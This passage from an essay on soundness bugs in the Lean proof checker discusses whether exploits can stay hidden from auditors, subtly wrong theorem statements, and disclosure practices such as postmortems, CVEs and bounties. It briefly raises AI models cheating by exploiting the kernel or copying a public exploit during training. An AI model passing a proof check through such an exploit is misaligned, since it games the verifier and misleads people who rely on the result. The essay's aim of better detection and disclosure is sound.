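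The other bettor, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. They worry about small exploits in very large projects, since models can generate 100 million lines of code. But they doubt that an exploit can stay hidden for two days once experts are looking. An exploit built to fool the kernel tends to break when somebody prints it, re-elaborates it or inspects it with a new tool, and auditors can invent new tools faster than anyone can adapt an existing file to evade them. Auditors can also study the exported proof without running the attacker's code.

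The metaprogrammer has the better argument on kernel exploits, at least for projects small enough to search thoroughly. But the terms also cover subtly wrong statements, which the metaprogrammer admits to having analysed only lightly. Re-elaborating a wrong definition produces no error. In a result such as the classification of finite simple groups, where thousands of lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, a mistake could easily go unnoticed during two days of discussion. The affirmative side could therefore win without any bug in Lean.

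The terms also don't cover the worst outcome, in which everyone accepts a flawed proof for the whole year and so nobody knows that the affirmative side should have won.

### Which institutions exist

| Practice | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Public postmortems | Two from Lean's developers in August 2026 | Routine reports on flaws found in private training runs |
| Regression tests | Old exploits in the Lean Kernel Arena | Similar shared tests for most answer-matching programs |
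| Security identifiers | One for the Collatz bug | Identifiers for every soundness bug |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Support from the Lean FRO for experts | A standing cash bounty, as far as is publicly known |
| Correction of past results | Individual corrections | A shared register of what each bug affects |

The postmortems are the strongest of these. De Moura published the first within four days of the fix, with a timeline, an account of why nanoda had also failed, and links to the repairs. The exploit became a regression test, which should fail if a later change brings the bug back.

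Security identifiers are newer to proof checking. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that many organisations check automatically for the software they use. On August 2, Brossard wrote that Lean had no published security policy and had not enabled private reporting on GitHub, and asked for a CVE. VulnCheck published one, CVE-2026-72844, on August 20, so anyone who relied on the catalogue learned of the bug 23 days after the fix. Brossard's advisory also stated that no stable release contained the fix, although the Lean Language Reference dates version 4.32.2 to July 28. An official advisory on the day of the fix would have avoided both problems.

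Cryptography has a more established routine for handling soundness bugs. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how an AI auditor found one in a library for OpenVM, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. People at Chaliasos and Pham's company confirmed the bug, worked out which projects it affected and handled the disclosure. The bug received a CVE, and as far as they know, all of OpenVM's partners have upgraded. The two bettors want the same for Lean and ask developers not to dismiss soundness bugs as uninteresting. But a CVE identifies the affected versions of Lean, not the affected theorems, so it helps only people who recorded their versions.

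Private reporting would matter most where a false pass has immediate effects. The Collatz exploit was public for three days before the fix. During that time, a model in training could have copied it, or someone could have used it to collect money from a site that paid for proofs automatically. Most mathematicians lost nothing by the delay, since they could recheck their proofs later.

When someone proposed automatic cash bounties for Lean theorems in 2024, Mario Carneiro, the developer of lean4lean, objected that Lean wasn't designed for this and that money would encourage people to exploit it. Niels Voss replied that encouraging exploits might not be a bad thing. Kim Morrison suggested a bounty for a proof of `False`, which would openly pay people to report a contradiction. That seems the better design, because a bounty on an ordinary theorem pays the same for an exploit as for a proof,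 and anyone who wins with an exploit has a reason to keep it secret.

Correcting past results still depends on whoever published them. Artificial Wasteland added a dated note to each page where it had corrected a claim. Researchers who publish a proof can keep a similar record by stating the Lean version, the kernels and the date of the last check next to the theorem, and updating that line whenever they recheck the proof after a soundness fix.
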